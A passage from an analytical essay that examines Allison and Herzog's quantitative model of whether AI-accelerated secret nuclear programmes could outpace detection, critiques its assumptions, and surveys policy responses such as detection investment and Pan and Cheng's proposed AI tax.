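Detection collapses within about three years, and the proliferators overtake the detectors after 6.27 years. Allison and Herzog assume that states begin secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Detectors find nearly all of these programmes until the proliferators overtake them, but about 90% escape afterwards, so each further year adds an average of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. The remaining 3.73 years of the decade therefore add about 0.17, which is the published result for the whole decade. This means a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

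The other cases differ mainly in when the crossover comes. In the middle case, proliferators' ability at first doubles about every two years. In the fastest, it doubles every seven months, a rate that Allison and Herzog take from the recent progress of AI models. They also consider a "moonshot", in which governments invest heavily in detection and achieve three large improvements within six years. To account for states responding to opportunity, they let the rate of attempts rise as much as fourfold when proliferators are far ahead.

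| | Slow AI progress | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until proliferators overtake | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Expected undetected attempts in ten years | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Years until they overtake, with heavy investment in detection | 10.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Expected attempts, with heavy investment | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Expected attempts if states respond to opportunity | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
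| Expected attempts with both | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Heavy investment almost eliminates the risk if AI progresses slowly and halves it in the middle case. In the fastest case it delays the crossover by only about four months, because the second and third improvements arrive after the proliferators are far ahead. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

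### How much depends on the assumptions

Allison and Herzog present their model as a way of thinking about the problem, not a forecast. Nobody has measured the starting values of 20 and 50, or knows how to. They get the rate of attempts by assuming that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives about 0.05 a year. As a check, they count the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. They find four, or two if they leave out those that began before 1991, and the smaller number gives about 0.06 a year. But the model needs a rate that includes undetected programmes, and no historical record can supply it.

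The growth rates are a larger problem, because even if AI models double some of their abilities every seven months, states may not double their ability to enrich uranium in secret as quickly. Allison and Herzog account for physical limits with a ceiling of 120, about twice the detectors' final score in the cases without heavy investment, so the limits begin to matter only after the proliferators have overtaken the detectors. The lowest ceiling Allison and Herzog tested was 100. With a ceiling of 40, detectors would stay ahead for the whole decade even in the fastest case, and the expected number of undetected attempts would be far below 0.01. There is no better evidence for 40 than for 120. Choosing between them assumes an answer to whether scarce material still holds back a programme that has excellent advice, so the model can't be used to answer that question.

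The benefit of heavy investment also depends on the ten-year cutoff. In the slow case the proliferators are only two points behind at the end of the decade, and they would take the lead about four months later if detection did not improve again. The investment therefore gains about four years. Diplomats could make good use of that time, but the benefit is much smaller than the published 98% reduction in risk suggests.

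In Allison and Herzog's formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% lowers the risk by only about 6% once proliferators are far ahead, because the share of programmes that escape falls from 90% to 85%. Their article is therefore wrong to say that this change would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Halving the underlying rate of attempts would halve every result in the table. The worst case would fall from 1.44 to 0.72, a bigger improvement than heavy investment in detection achieves. The model thus gives some support to alliances and security guarantees, but only because it takes the number of attempts as given and leaves out what reducing it would require.

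An undetected attempt also may not produce a bomb. The model has no step at which a programme fails for technical reasons, although by Hymans's count six of the ten programmes begun since 1970 failed. It also leaves out what happens after detection. Other governments knew a good deal about North Korea's work and did not stop it. The first omission makes the model overstate the chance of a bomb and the second makes it understate that chance, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

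In the fastest case, proliferators would have overtaken detection during 2026. There is no public sign of this, but with one attempt expected every twenty years, a single year without a known attempt is almost no evidence either way. Whatever the exact numbers, if AI improves secret production quickly, detection that improves only every few years will fall behind, and most of the damage will come before governments have reacted.

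### Whether governments would react in time

Montgomery and his critics agree on much of the history. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and governments responded by giving the IAEA wider powers through the Additional Protocol. After the Khan network was exposed, governments tightened export controls and began to search trade data more carefully. Montgomery thinks the system tends to correct itself, and he expects new technology to have little net effect over time. Allison and Herzog argue that it improves only after a crisis, while companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons.

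Both descriptions fit the past because the technology changed slowly enough for governments to catch up. If AI shortened the delays that Khan's customers faced, that record of catching up would be less reassuring. Montgomery's argument is strongest if production stays slow and hard to hide, and the evidence on heat and large plants suggests it mostly still is.

Verification agencies are also slow to adopt existing software. Allison and Herzog say that promising software can sit unused for years while states argue about sovereignty, companies protect their secrets and officials check that it works. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspectors and technology companies to develop new detection methods and deploy them faster.

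Pan and Cheng suggest a way to pay for such work. They treat the danger from AI like pollution, as a harm that companies impose on everyone else, and propose a tax on AI products that rises with their contribution to the risk of nuclear and other such weapons. Companies could earn credits against the tax by building tools for inspectors. The tax would be difficult to set, because officials would first have to know how much each model helps with nuclear weapons, and secrecy has so far kept nearly all such results from the public. The credits look more practical, since inspectors can test a detection tool on sites they already know about.

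Pan and Cheng also concede that companies and officials cannot watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Officials would then have to detect a programme by its physical signs, such as heat, purchases and construction, which is another reason to invest in finding those signs.

Governments have shown little interest in this. Pan and Cheng hoped that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take up the use of AI for verification. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the conference ended without agreement on a final document and that the nuclear-armed states have responded to growing risks by spending on deterrence instead of cooperation. The heavy investment that Allison and Herzog describe would have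 had to produce its first large improvement by about now.
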